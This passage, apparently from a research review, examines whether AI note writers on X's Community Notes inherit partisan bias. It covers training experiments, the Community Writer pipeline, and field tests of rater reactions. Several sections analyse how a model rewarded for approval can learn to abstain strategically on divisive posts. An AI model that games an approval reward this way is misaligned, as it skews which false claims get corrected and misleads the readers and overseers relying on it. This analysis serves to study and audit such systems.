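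When the researchers trained the program on Twitter replies alone, its average score for refutation was 0.80, compared with 0.93 when they added the students' replies. Its scores for politeness and evidence were also lower, even though the researchers had first removed the worst Twitter replies and used the same rewards both times. The rewards therefore didn't fully make up for worse examples, though the smaller amount of data may also have hurt the results.

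The automatic classifiers that produced those scores had also supplied the training rewards, and a model usually scores well on the classifier it was trained against. Two human judges provided a more independent check. They agreed on 46 of 50 comparisons, and in those they preferred the program's reply to the real Twitter reply 76% of the time.

Training can weaken qualities that the reward omits. When He and colleagues rewarded only politeness, the program's politeness score rose from 0.87 to 0.95, but its refutation score fell from 0.83 to 0.72 and its evidence score fell from 0.69 to 0.63, making its corrections less useful. Rewarding cross-party approval could similarly reduce accuracy if the two conflict. The experiment did not measure partisanship, so it shows that habits of writing can carry over from a crowd to a model, but it does not show that political bias does.

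In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether misinformation detectors inherit political bias from their training text. They took RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and further trained four copies, one each on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. They then trained the original and all four copies to detect misinformation, using the same set of true and false statements from PolitiFact. Any difference between the resulting detectors had to come from the partisan text or from chance.

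Overall accuracy showed little of the effect. The original model scored 88.8% and the copy trained on left-leaning news scored 88.6%. The copies trained on right-leaning news and Reddit scored 86.5% and 86.0%. But the detectors with left-leaning training were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and missed more from outlets such as CNN and *The New York Times*. Those with right-leaning training did the opposite.

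The paper gives two examples of this pattern. The right-leaning detectors accepted a false passage in which Donald Trump described a national crime epidemic, but the left-leaning ones flagged it. The left-leaning detectors accepted a false passage in which Bernie Sanders compared water bills in Flint and Burlington, which the right-leaning ones flagged.

This is strong evidence that partisan text can affect later judgments of truth, because the researchers controlled everything else in the training. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a current model, which is far bigger and can search for evidence. The partisan text came from news articles and forums, and no one has shown that contributors' notes would have the same effect.

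Feng and colleagues' experiment offers some support for using both sides' judgments. Combining the partisan detectors raised accuracy to 90.9%, higher than any single detector achieved. This is consistent with each side catching errors that the other misses, which is the assumption behind treating cross-party agreement as a sign of accuracy. But combining several models often improves accuracy even when they have no political differences, and the researchers did not compare their combination with one made of non-partisan models.

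### Newer tests of political inheritance

Training data can also teach a model to use party as a shortcut. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) describes a set of PolitiFact statements in which 1,299 of 2,107 Republican statements (62%) and 633 of 1,440 Democratic statements (44%) were false. A model given only the speaker's party could use these rates to classify statements correctly more often than chance. But the rates partly reflect which statements PolitiFact chose to check, just as the party ratio in Community Notes partly reflects contributors' choices.

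Giving models the speaker's party along with the statement did not reliably improve their accuracy. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 were most accurate when they were given the statement alone. This is a reason to withhold party labels from a fact-checking model, though the model may still be able to infer the party from the wording.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found evidence of an internal partisan signal in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Tam used labelled text from Congress to identify the signal, which correctly ranked pairs of Republican and Democratic texts 94.5% of the time. Removing or strengthening the signal while the model was writing changed what it wrote. The experiment doesn't show that the signal makes fact-checks unfair.

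AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, came closer to testing fairness by keeping each claim the same and changing who posted it. They compared models before and after post-training, the stage when developers use example conversations and feedback to turn a general language model into an assistant. In a secondary analysis, they labelled the poster of 552 politically neutral claims a proud Democrat, a proud Republican or neither.

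Post-training made two models built on Llama 3.1 70B more inclined to doubt posts labelled Republican than posts labelled Democratic. The shift was roughly 0.8 percentage points in Meta's version and 2.6 in Tülu 3, another developer's version. Post-training shifted a third model, OLMo 2 32B, about one point in the opposite direction. These effects are small, and AlDahoul and Zaki gave no margins of error for them. Elsewhere in the project, training changed a model's reaction to a poster's favourite-colour emoji by about as much as the two smaller shifts. The results do not support a claim that post-training generally favours one party.

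Their main experiment, on the poster's job, is more informative about how a bias can arise. Meta's version and Tülu 3 start from the same base model, but only Tülu 3 became more likely to call claims from people in lower-status jobs false, by just under one percentage point. OLMo 2, whose developers used similar post-training data, changed in the same way. The researchers traced the change in OLMo 2 to the training stage in which it learned to imitate example conversations. Before that stage, a lower-status job made the model slightly more likely to call a claim true, and afterwards slightly more likely to call it false.

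AlDahoul and Zaki then searched the 866,138 example conversations for a cause and found no source that paired lower-status jobs with doubting replies. A developer who removes openly partisan notes from a training set could likewise miss whatever produces a partisan effect. Comparing the model's verdicts before and after training is a more reliable check than reading the data.

None of these experiments trained one model on Democratic contributors' notes and another on Republican contributors' notes, then compared their corrections of equally misleading posts. X's data would allow an approximate version of this test, with writers grouped by rater factor. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the two models would differ, but they don't show how much, or whether rewarding agreement would remove the difference.

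### Better wording cannot change which posts get corrected

A reward for text compares possible notes on a post already chosen, so it can improve the notes on both parties' posts without making coverage more even. In the earlier example, the display rule was even-handed, but corrections appeared on 6% of misleading Republican posts and 2% of equally misleading Democratic ones.

If a well-trained model rewrites all the notes in that example and doubles their success rate, the figures rise to 12% and 4%. The ratio is still three to one, but the gap grows from four percentage points to eight. More people see accurate corrections, but the choice of posts is just as partisan as before.

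Li and colleagues list selecting posts as a separate stage, and a developer could apply different criteria to it. One of their suggestions is to choose posts whose notes are likely to gain helpful status. This would save raters' time, but it would direct the model away from the subjects on which the two sides disagree most. Selecting posts by their reach and an independent estimate of how misleading they are would avoid that, but more notes would never appear.

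On some subjects, no accurate note can satisfy both sides. Better wording can overcome an objection to tone, and a different source can overcome distrust of a particular newspaper, but neither helps if people object to the conclusion. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) discusses this difficulty for decentralised fact-checking on polarising topics. A model that is allowed to write nothing can learn to do so on such subjects.

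Suppose a developer gives a model one point for each helpful note, subtracts one for each rejected note, and gives none for an undecided note or for abstaining. In Singh and colleagues' political data, 3.57% of notes were helpful and 4.19% were rejected. A model that performed only as well as the average contributor would lose about 0.6 points per 100 notes, so it would score higher by writing none. A more capable model would write notes only on posts where it predicted a positive score.

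X's limits on automated writers create a similar incentive. According to Miller and colleagues, a writer can submit 50 notes a day if its helpful notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of its recent total, and 500 a day if the margin is 20%. A writer can raise this margin by dropping a subject on which notes rarely succeed, even if all its notes on that subject are accurate.

*Better with Experience* (2026) describes a program for writing health notes that can search for evidence, write a note, or abstain when the evidence can't support a reliable correction. Abstaining is the right decision in that case, but a program that abstains because it predicts that one side will object may behave identically on a given post. Experts have to check the claims that the program skipped to tell the two apart.

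Abstention can also favour one party. Suppose an accurate correction of a false claim popular on the right wins approval from 95% of the left and 15% of the right, while a correction of a false claim popular on the left wins approval from 95% of the right and 35% of the left. In the simplified version of X's formula, the first correction scores 0.35 and fails, while the second scores 0.45 and passes. A model trained on these outcomes would learn to correct the left's false claim and ignore the right's, because right-leaning raters in this example are less willing to approve corrections to their own side's claims. If the approval rates were reversed, the model would favour the left instead.

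## X's Community Writer, a model trained on Community Notes data

X began admitting AI note writers to Community Notes in September 2025. The largest is the company's own, the Community Writer, which uses a version of the language model Grok trained on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs the programme, describe its design and give its results for 2–29 June 2026:

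| Measure | Community Writer's share |
|---|---|
| Notes proposed | 41% |
| Notes with helpful status | 52% |
| Views of notes with helpful status | 55% |
| Ratings received | 22% |

Community Writer's notes were about 1.6 times as likely to gain helpful status as those from all other writers combined, and they used about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note.

The Community Writer collects posts that users have questioned, predicts which could earn a helpful note, drafts notes, discards most of them and later deletes notes that raters dislike. Users' requests or contributors' ratings influence each step, so partisan bias could enter at any point.

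### Posts that users question

X offers AI writers four feeds of posts, sorted by how strongly users have signalled that a post may need a note:

| Feed | Posts per day | Minimum signal from users | Share of posts with helpful human notes that the feed contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 70.3% |
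| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect signal, such as a reply asking Grok whether the post is true | 73.4% |

Requests reflect the preferences of the people who make them. In Chuai and colleagues' earlier data, requests leaned very slightly towards Democratic posts, while contributors' notes on the requested posts leaned very slightly towards Republican ones. Feeds built from requests could therefore offset some of the contributors' partisan selection, or replace it with the requesters' own. An organised group of requesters has limited power over the XXL feed, because a single sceptical reply is enough to add a post that the group ignores.

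X also gives requesters a helpfulness score based on how their earlier requests turned out. Suppose two users request notes on 100 equally misleading posts each, one choosing only Republican posts and the other only Democratic ones. If raters approve 10 notes on the Republican posts and 7 on the Democratic ones, the first user gets the better record, although both chose equally well. If X then gives the first user's requests more weight, the raters' partisan bias will also affect which posts are selected for notes.

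### Predicting which posts will earn a note

The Notable Post Model, a small neural network, estimates the chance that a post will receive a helpful note. Its inputs include likes, replies and views, the post's age and language, and a numerical summary of the text. They also include the author's follower count and the number, ratings and status of notes on the author's posts.

The author's party is not on the list, but the text and the author's history can both reveal it. The history is reasonable to include, because someone whose posts have often needed correction will probably need it again. But it also records whom contributors chose to correct, and Republican accounts that receive notes get more of them on average than Democratic ones. If partisan selection produced part of that difference, the model will treat that part as evidence about the accounts.

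The system's past selections can reinforce this. Miller and colleagues build some of the model's features from the Community Writer's record of submissions, and they train the model on posts with a helpful note from any source, including the Community Writer. If the system has never corrected an author, there is no record to raise the score of that author's next post, and a low score makes a correction less likely. Because the Community Writer produces half of all helpful notes, future training data increasingly reflects its earlier selections.

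The model has the most influence on the XXL feed, where it discards 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those that received a helpful note from a human. Miller and colleagues don't report the party affiliation of the people who wrote the discarded posts.

A discarded post can return if more users ask for a note, because the system applies the model less strictly to the Large feed and not at all to the Small one. This delays any correction, since the median post is about 3 hours old when it enters the XXL feed and about 10 hours old when it enters the Small one. If the model underrated one party's misleading posts, some would still get corrections, but only after many more people had seen them.

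### CN Grok and Grok 4.20

Two language models then research each post, and each model writes up to three drafts. Both can search the web and X, and can decline to write if they find that a post needs no correction or that there are no good sources.

Grok 4.20 is a general model working from detailed instructions. It has to decide whether a post is misleading, whether the error matters enough for readers to value a note, and how to correct it concisely and objectively. CN Grok needs only a short prompt because its developers trained it further to research and write notes, using information about what people had found helpful.

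Miller and colleagues do not say whether CN Grok learned from average approval or from agreement across viewpoints, the detail that matters most for partisanship.

CN Grok's prompt also includes the sources that requesters suggested most often, which are links to other posts on X. These can point the model to facts it would have missed. Requesters can therefore influence the evidence as well as the choice of post, and those who want an opponent corrected will probably suggest material that hurts the opponent. The model also does its own research, so it may ignore poor suggestions.

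A small classifier called ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model. It predicts whether people will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. It was trained on note statuses and the reasons raters ticked when rating earlier notes. Partisans may be quicker to see opinion in a note that hurts their side, and a classifier trained on their answers could associate one side's arguments or vocabulary with opinion.

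Any such bias would also affect AI writers other than X's own, because every new AI writer has to pass a test that uses the same classifier. The test is lenient, however, requiring only that at least 30% of a new writer's 50 latest notes score above the lowest-scoring fifth of helpful notes and that no more than 30% fall in the range of the lowest 5%.

### Filters before submission

Raters never see most of the system's drafts. The figures for all the feeds add up to about 240,000 cases in June in which the system drafted something for a post, with some posts counted more than once. It submitted notes in about 40,000 of those cases, and about 3,600 led to helpful status. X's public data contain only the submitted notes, so an audit of those data would miss about five-sixths of the cases in which the Community Writer drafted something.

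The main filter, the Helpfulness Rejector, is another version of Grok trained to predict whether a note will gain helpful status. It is stricter with posts from the larger feeds, and on the two largest it is stricter still when the Notable Post Model gave the post a low score. A bias in the Notable Post Model can therefore affect the results twice, first when it selects posts and again when the filter uses its scores. Suppose the model keeps 60% of one party's misleading posts and 40% of the other's, and the filter then passes drafts on 20% and 15% of those. The system would submit notes on 12% of the first party's misleading posts and 6% of the second's, so the ratio between the parties would rise from 1.5 to 2.

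The Recent Context Rejector compares each draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest helpful notes and 100 latest failures, and blocks drafts that repeat a specific mistake. This lets the system adapt to ratings within days, without retraining. It could also spread the effect of partisan rating. If one side's supporters reject several accurate notes about a candidate, the filter may block the next accurate note on the same subject before anyone can rate it.

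The Screenshot Rejector, which has less to do with raters' opinions, compares images and video in a post with screenshots of the sources that a draft cites. If the draft claims that a video is old, for example, the source has to contain the same video. A last filter checks whether a revised note differs enough from an earlier one on the same post to be worth raters' time.

### Deletion after the first ratings

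Once contributors can see a note, the Community Writer checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed. The Deletion Model can remove a note after three ratings if its confidence is very high, and it applies its normal standard from the fifth rating on. It uses the number of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings, and the reasons raters gave, counted separately for raters with positive, neutral and negative rater factors.

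This grouping lets the model distinguish a note that everyone dislikes from one that only one side dislikes, a difference that a simple average would hide. But the model predicts a note's final status, and firm opposition from one side is often enough to keep a note from being displayed. The grouping therefore improves the prediction without making the system more likely to keep an accurate but divisive note.

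Early ratings also depend on who arrives first, so a note that would eventually have passed could disappear. An accurate correction that 85% of left-leaning raters and 40% of right-leaning raters would approve scores 0.625 − 0.2 = 0.425 in the simplified formula used earlier, just enough for display. If the first three raters all lean right, the chance that all three reject it is 0.6³, or about 22%. If they all lean left, the chance is 0.15³, or about 0.3%.

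A human contributor's note usually stays available in the same situation, and later ratings can still earn it helpful status. Notes are deleted early because volunteers' time is scarce, and 54% of undecided notes receive fewer than the ten ratings that a note effectively needs for helpful status. Deletion leaves volunteers more time for other notes, but the deleted notes may disproportionately concern subjects on which the two sides disagree.

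### Why the success rate cannot settle the question

Miller and colleagues break their results down by topic, but neither the paper nor its appendices report them by the post author's party or the rater's leaning. The overall success rate can't replace that breakdown because it doesn't show how notes are divided between the parties. A system that submits 500 notes on each party's posts and succeeds with 50 on each side has a success rate of 10%. The rate is also 10% for a system that submits 900 notes on one party's posts and 100 on the other's, and succeeds with 90 and 10.

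The Community Writer predicts approval several times before submitting a note, so we would also expect a high success rate for that reason. Some of its advantage comes from writing better notes and some from skipping posts on which any note would fail. The comparison with other AI writers doesn't separate the two, because those writers took 95% of their notes from the Small and Large feeds, while the Community Writer also used feeds larger than these. Among notes with enough ratings, its success rate was higher than theirs, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). Training on Community Notes data may therefore have added little to what other developers achieved without it, although the Community Writer was working with harder feeds.

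The most promising sign is the Community Writer's coverage. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no note from a human and 30% had none from an AI. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note, found it good enough and didn't write their own. But contributors may never have written about many of the posts without a human note, including misleading posts from their own side. In that case, the Community Writer would be covering some of the posts that contributors skip for partisan reasons.

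AI notes may also have displaced some human ones. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before the first AI writer began, and September 2026. If the Community Writer's share was still 52% then, all other writers together produced about 11% fewer helpful notes than humans alone had a year earlier. As human writers do less, the Community Writer's choice of posts has more effect on the balance of notes between the parties.

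### What the open code and data would allow researchers to test

SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code and prompts, as well as the training code for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model. X publishes the notes and ratings. Researchers could use these together to run several direct tests for partisan bias.

The easiest way to test whether Community Writer reproduces contributors' partisan bias is to compare the parties of users whose posts have only an AI note with those of users whose posts have only a human note, inferring party from the accounts they follow. A more even party split among users with AI notes would suggest that the AI corrects some of what contributors overlook. The result would still depend on how misleading the two sets of posts were.

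Researchers could have a politically balanced panel judge a random sample of posts from the feeds, then compare how often equally misleading posts from each party get notes. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between note rates of 10% and 15%, they would need about 700 misleading posts per party. The XXL feed is open to any developer whose AI writer has at least 100 more helpful notes than rejected ones over 90 days and who meets X's other quality limits.

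Researchers could also retrain the Notable Post Model without the author's note history. If the gap between the parties then shrank among equally misleading posts, the model had been reproducing contributors' earlier choices through that history. If the gap stayed the same, it would have another cause, perhaps the posts' text or how widely people shared them.

The Deletion Model is easier to audit because researchers can apply it to old notes that nobody deleted. Miller and colleagues did this to compare types of writer. Splitting the same results by the party of the post's author would show how often the model would have removed notes that later gained helpful status, and whether it did so more often for notes correcting one party.

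Testing the notes' text for partisan bias requires ratings from both left-leaning and right-leaning raters. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) relate each rating to the rater's factor and to whether an AI wrote the note, and the same analysis would work for the Community Writer. On a random 10% of posts, X's system could also submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside the CN Grok note if both passed the filters. Comparing how each group of raters responded to the two notes would help isolate what the extra training changed, if X identified which model wrote each one.

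It would be harder to test CN Grok on invented posts that differ only in the author's party. Miller and colleagues describe releasing code and prompts but do not mention releasing the trained model. Building a copy is not an alternative, because X's terms forbid using its content or programming interfaces to train foundation models.

### Other evidence on AI writers

The think tank R Street analysed AI notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 by 24 automated accounts from several developers. The accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of all notes in that period. Of these, 18.0% gained helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The advantage was larger for political notes (15.8% against 5.7%) and smaller for notes on war and conflict (13.2% against 7.1%).

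R Street attributes this success to direct, well-sourced and neutral writing. Raters' explanations give that view some support, since those who rejected AI notes were less likely to call them argumentative or biased than those who rejected human notes. But the AI writers also covered different material. They labeled 39.4% of their notes as concerning manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for human writers. People on both sides can agree that a photograph of a senator is fabricated, even though the subject is political.

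The human average also includes notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which AI writers cannot submit. These make up 17.6% of human notes. If none of them gained helpful status, the rate for the remaining human notes would be 10.8%, which would reduce the AI advantage but not remove it.

R Street prefers another measure, the "verdict success rate", which counts only notes that X eventually rated helpful or not helpful. By this measure, AI notes succeeded 88.8% of the time and human notes 68.5%. The measure is unsuitable for studying partisanship because it excludes the notes most likely to have divided the parties. According to R Street, it leaves out notes that a filter blocked because their ratings were sharply polarised.

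This group appears to be large, based on R Street's figures. About 22,500 AI notes were undecided, and only 7,040 of those were just waiting for more ratings. If the filter blocked the rest, it stopped about 15,500 notes, roughly half of all AI notes. Counting those as failures would lower the AI writers' success rate from 88.8% to about 26%. R Street does not give a comparable figure for human notes, so AI writers may still do better, but their notes do receive polarised ratings.

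The most common complaint about AI notes, "note not needed", is also hard to interpret. Raters chose it in 50.6% of their unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. R Street gives examples of AI writers fact-checking jokes, including a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character. But partisans can also use the complaint to protect a misleading post from their own side. Separating the complaints by rater factor would help distinguish the two cases, because both sides should object to a note on a harmless joke.

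The sources AI writers cite may also affect how raters judge their notes. These writers relied heavily on news agencies, the BBC and professional fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact. These are strong sources for many claims, but Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters that seems to reflect trust in such institutions. A writer could avoid sounding partisan and still fail to convince raters who distrust its sources.

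### A few operators behind most of the notes

In autumn 2025, eight automated accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

Indicator described the operators as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", but later evidence points to X itself. Miller and colleagues explain that the Community Writer uses several accounts, and DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Several accounts that share prompts, filters and models are closer to one contributor than to six. A small minority of contributors also dominated human note writing, but there were thousands of them and they could make different mistakes.

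The Community Writer has the same submission limits as other AI writers, and its notes go through the same scoring. These rules prevent X from publishing whatever its model writes, but they offer little protection against a consistent partisan lean in the choice of posts.

### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let contributors help write notes as well as rate them. When a top writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to produce a new version. Top writers made up 3.5% of the human writers active in June, so fewer people choose the posts than with the request feeds.

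*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 note versions that Grok had written by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts. The people who rated them were more experienced and more polarised than other raters. Polarisation was measured with a bimodality coefficient, which is higher when raters cluster at two ends of the scale. It was 0.664 for Collaborative Notes and 0.551 for other notes, and an even spread would score about 0.56. The coefficient does not show which side had more raters.

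About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim in the draft, 21% concerned Community Notes policy, such as whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Another 6.7% were value judgments, which expressed a personal or political opinion. Grok adopted 1.2% of the value judgments (fewer than ten), compared with 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of edits to wording or format.

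Grok therefore seems to ignore openly partisan comments. But someone who wants to hurt an opponent may suggest a damaging fact that is true and well sourced. To find out whether Grok favours one side, researchers would have to compare how often it adopts similar suggestions from left-leaning and right-leaning contributors, which De and colleagues do not report. They also used Grok 4.20 to judge whether each suggestion had been adopted, so the judge may miss some of the same things as the writer.

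The final version of a note scored significantly higher than the first, and notes with more revisions improved more. Feedback probably explains some of the improvement, but chance could explain some too. X replaces badly rated versions more readily, and when a low score is partly bad luck, the next version will usually score higher even if the text is no better. The raters also changed, as only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second.

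Among 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion, helpfulness scores rose by 0.085 more when an adopted suggestion challenged a claim in the draft. They rose by 0.034 less when at least one of the people making suggestions had an extreme rater factor, beyond 0.5 in either direction. The second difference is small compared with the score of 0.40 that a note needs to be displayed, and the suggesters may not have caused it. Extreme partisans are likely to gather at divisive posts, where it would be hard for any revision to win over both sides.

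Despite the revisions, only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes gained helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. Collaborative Notes did worse on every topic, so political conflict is unlikely to be the main reason. A shortage of raters is a better explanation. The median Collaborative Note had five raters across all its versions, half the number a note effectively needs to be displayed, while the median human note had 23. The posts they addressed may also have been harder to write notes for, since 76.5% of them had attracted no other note.

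### AI criticism of human drafts

An earlier experiment reversed the roles, with people writing the notes and an AI giving feedback. In *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) asked 455 Democrats and 438 Republicans to write notes on political posts. Each participant then received randomly assigned feedback from GPT-4, which argued against the note, supported it with further arguments, or restated it neutrally. The participants revised their notes, and 1,354 other Democrats and Republicans rated both versions.

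The researchers measured how much people used the feedback by comparing its wording with that of the final note. The two were least similar when the feedback argued against the writer's note. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because neutral feedback repeats what the writer has already written and so resembles the final note even if the writer changes nothing.

Notes that were closer to the feedback were more likely to have improved, according to raters from both parties. Counterarguments had the strongest association, but their lead over supportive feedback depended on who was rating. For each increase of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the odds of a better rating rose by the following amounts, beyond the rise seen with neutral feedback:

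| Raters | Counterarguments | Supportive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45% | 44% |
| Republicans | 46% | 25% |

Democratic raters thus saw almost no difference between the two kinds of feedback, while Republican raters saw a larger benefit from counterarguments. The experiment randomly assigned feedback to writers, who then chose whether to use it. More careful writers may have been both more willing to consider an objection and better at revising, so the experiment does not establish that using a counterargument caused the improvement.

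Participants used the feedback about equally whether the post came from their own party or the other one. Attributing the feedback to an AI rather than a human expert made no significant difference. This is encouraging for a platform that wants to show writers the other side's arguments before anyone rates their notes. Every participant in the counterargument group received opposing arguments, whereas a draft in Collaborative Notes gets them only if contributors who disagree write them.

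Mohammadi and Yasseri measured the notes' helpfulness but did not check their accuracy. GPT-4 was instructed to argue against every note, even correct ones, so some writers may have pleased more raters by softening a correct claim.

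## A field test of AI-written notes with left-leaning and right-leaning raters

The overall success rates of X's Community Writer and other AI writers do not show whether left-leaning and right-leaning raters liked their notes equally. Li and Bakker, two researchers at MIT, tested this by running their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts, and 42,521 people rated the two sets of notes 108,169 times. The raters were ordinary contributors using the platform as usual, so they had less reason than paid survey participants to give the answers a researcher might want.

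### A writer that followed a prompt

The researchers wrote prompts for two general-purpose models, Grok-4-fast and GPT-5-mini, rather than training a model on Community Notes. They spent about a month refining the system by looking for recurring faults in its notes.

For each post that users had flagged, Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence. Its instructions were to include outlets from the left, centre and right, and to check who had written the post and how people had replied, which helps to identify jokes. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It skipped 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient. For the rest, it used Grok's evidence to write a note of under 280 characters, with instructions to stay neutral and aim for approval from people with different viewpoints. Neither model received existing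 notes or ratings.

Contributors' judgments directly affected the notes only at the final check, where X's ClaimOpinion classifier, trained on earlier ratings, screened out opinionated drafts. The test is therefore a useful baseline for a writer trained on the crowd's data, such as X's own. If a writer without that training already appeals more to one side, the same pattern in a trained writer does not necessarily come from the crowd.

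### What raters on each side preferred

Li and Bakker grouped people by rater factor. They counted raters below −0.15 as left-leaning, those above 0.15 as right-leaning and the rest as neutral. For each note, they calculated the share of each group's ratings that were "helpful", then averaged across notes:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
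| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups of raters preferred the AI notes to the human ones, by about 11 points on the left, 13 in the middle and 6 on the right. But the left and right rated the human notes almost equally, while the AI notes scored about 6 points higher on the left than on the right. The human notes may look more balanced than they were, because notes that please only the left and notes that please only the right cancel out in an average.

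These averages give a note with two right-leaning ratings the same weight as one with two hundred, and they ignore differences in leniency between raters. The main analysis is a regression that adjusts for both and uses X's 0-to-1 rating scale. With *f* as the rater factor, the estimate is:

predicted rating = 0.785 − 0.015*f* − 0.175*f*² + AI × (0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²)

"AI" equals 1 for an AI note and 0 for a human one. The model also gives each rater and each note an adjustment of its own, which helps it tell a harsh rater from a poor note. The part in brackets is the AI advantage, meaning how much higher a rater at position *f* would rate an AI note than a human one. The *f*² term makes the advantage shrink towards both ends of the scale, and the *f* term makes it shrink faster on the right:

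| Rater factor | AI advantage |
|---|---|
| −1.0 (far left) | 0.001 |
| −0.5 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 (far right) | −0.173 |

On the left, the advantage of AI-written notes lasts until a rater factor of about −1.0. On the right, it reaches zero near 0.55, and raters beyond that point preferred human notes. The figures for the far left and far right are less reliable, because the formula fits a smooth curve whatever the real pattern is. The difference between the sides is more reliable, because two alternative versions of the model put the zero point on the right even closer to the centre, at about 0.4, and leave the one on the left near −1.0.

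A further version drops the curve and estimates the advantage separately for each group. The advantage is 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 among left-leaning raters and 0.012 among right-leaning ones. The advantage among right-leaning raters may be zero, because notes vary so much in quality that chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.014 between two sets of this size.

Right-leaning raters preferred AI notes by about six points in the simple averages and by about one point in the regression. The regression gives more weight to notes with many ratings, so right-leaning raters may have liked AI notes less on the posts that drew the most attention. The published results include no test of this.

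Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes achieved "broader cross-ideological acceptance than human-written notes", though they also report that the advantage falls more steeply on the right. The simple averages support their conclusion, but the regression supports only the narrower claim that AI notes did much better with the left and the centre, about as well with the moderate right, and worse with the far right.

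X's scoring rule would still reward notes like these. In the group estimates, the average of the left's and right's ratings is about 0.79 for AI notes and 0.74 for human notes. The simplified formula used earlier would give the average AI note a factor of about −0.06, a slight left lean far from the limit of −0.5. A rule designed to reward agreement can thus favour a writer even when almost all of the improvement in ratings comes from one side.

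The advantage also varied by subject. Among raters at the centre of the scale, it was 0.170 for health, 0.113 for politics and elections, and too small to distinguish from zero for AI-generated content. The writer's success with centrists therefore extended to controversial subjects. The researchers do not report how left-leaning and right-leaning raters differed within each subject.

### Better ratings, fewer displayed notes

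Despite their better ratings, only 13.07% of the AI notes gained helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Raters also rejected a smaller share of the AI notes (1.12%, compared with 4.13%), so a larger share remained undecided.

Timing explains at least part of this, because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note. Because X's algorithm scores notes with few ratings cautiously, a good note that arrives late can stay hidden.

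One way to adjust for this is to compare only notes with at least 30 ratings. Of these, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes gained helpful status. But this comparison favours the AI notes. Chuai and colleagues found in their study of disappearing notes that ratings rise sharply once X displays a note, so a minimum number of ratings mainly excludes notes that were never displayed. The 30-rating minimum excluded 58% of the AI notes but only 36% of the human ones.

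A fairer comparison uses only notes written on the same post within an hour of each other. Of these, 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes gained helpful status, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the comparison covers only 190 AI notes, about an eighth of the total.

The researchers' preferred solution was to keep only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, then run X's algorithm again. This left 13,721 ratings on 663 posts. The average helpfulness score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. After adjusting for differences between posts, the researchers found that AI notes had an advantage of 0.019, which is statistically significant but small compared with the score of 0.40 a note needs to be displayed. The raters in this subset were about as lenient as the others and had similar politics. The researchers did not separate the results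 by raters' politics, so this comparison doesn't show which side preferred the AI notes.

Individual raters' preferences were also slight. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71.0% of the time. They rated the AI note higher in 15.8% of cases and the human note higher in 13.2%. Much of the larger gap in the earlier averages may therefore come from differences in who rated the notes and which posts the notes were about.

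Much of the AI writers' lead across the platform probably comes from choosing promising posts. In the field test, human notes gained helpful status about twice as often as R Street found for human notes in general, because they were on posts that users had already flagged and an AI writer had judged worth correcting. Other AI writers may also be better than the one tested, which fell short of their average.

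### What raters praised and criticised

Li and Bakker compared the reasons that raters ticked for AI and human notes on the same posts:

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| *Among "helpful" and "somewhat helpful" ratings* | | |
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| *Among "not helpful" and "somewhat helpful" ratings* | | |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
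| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

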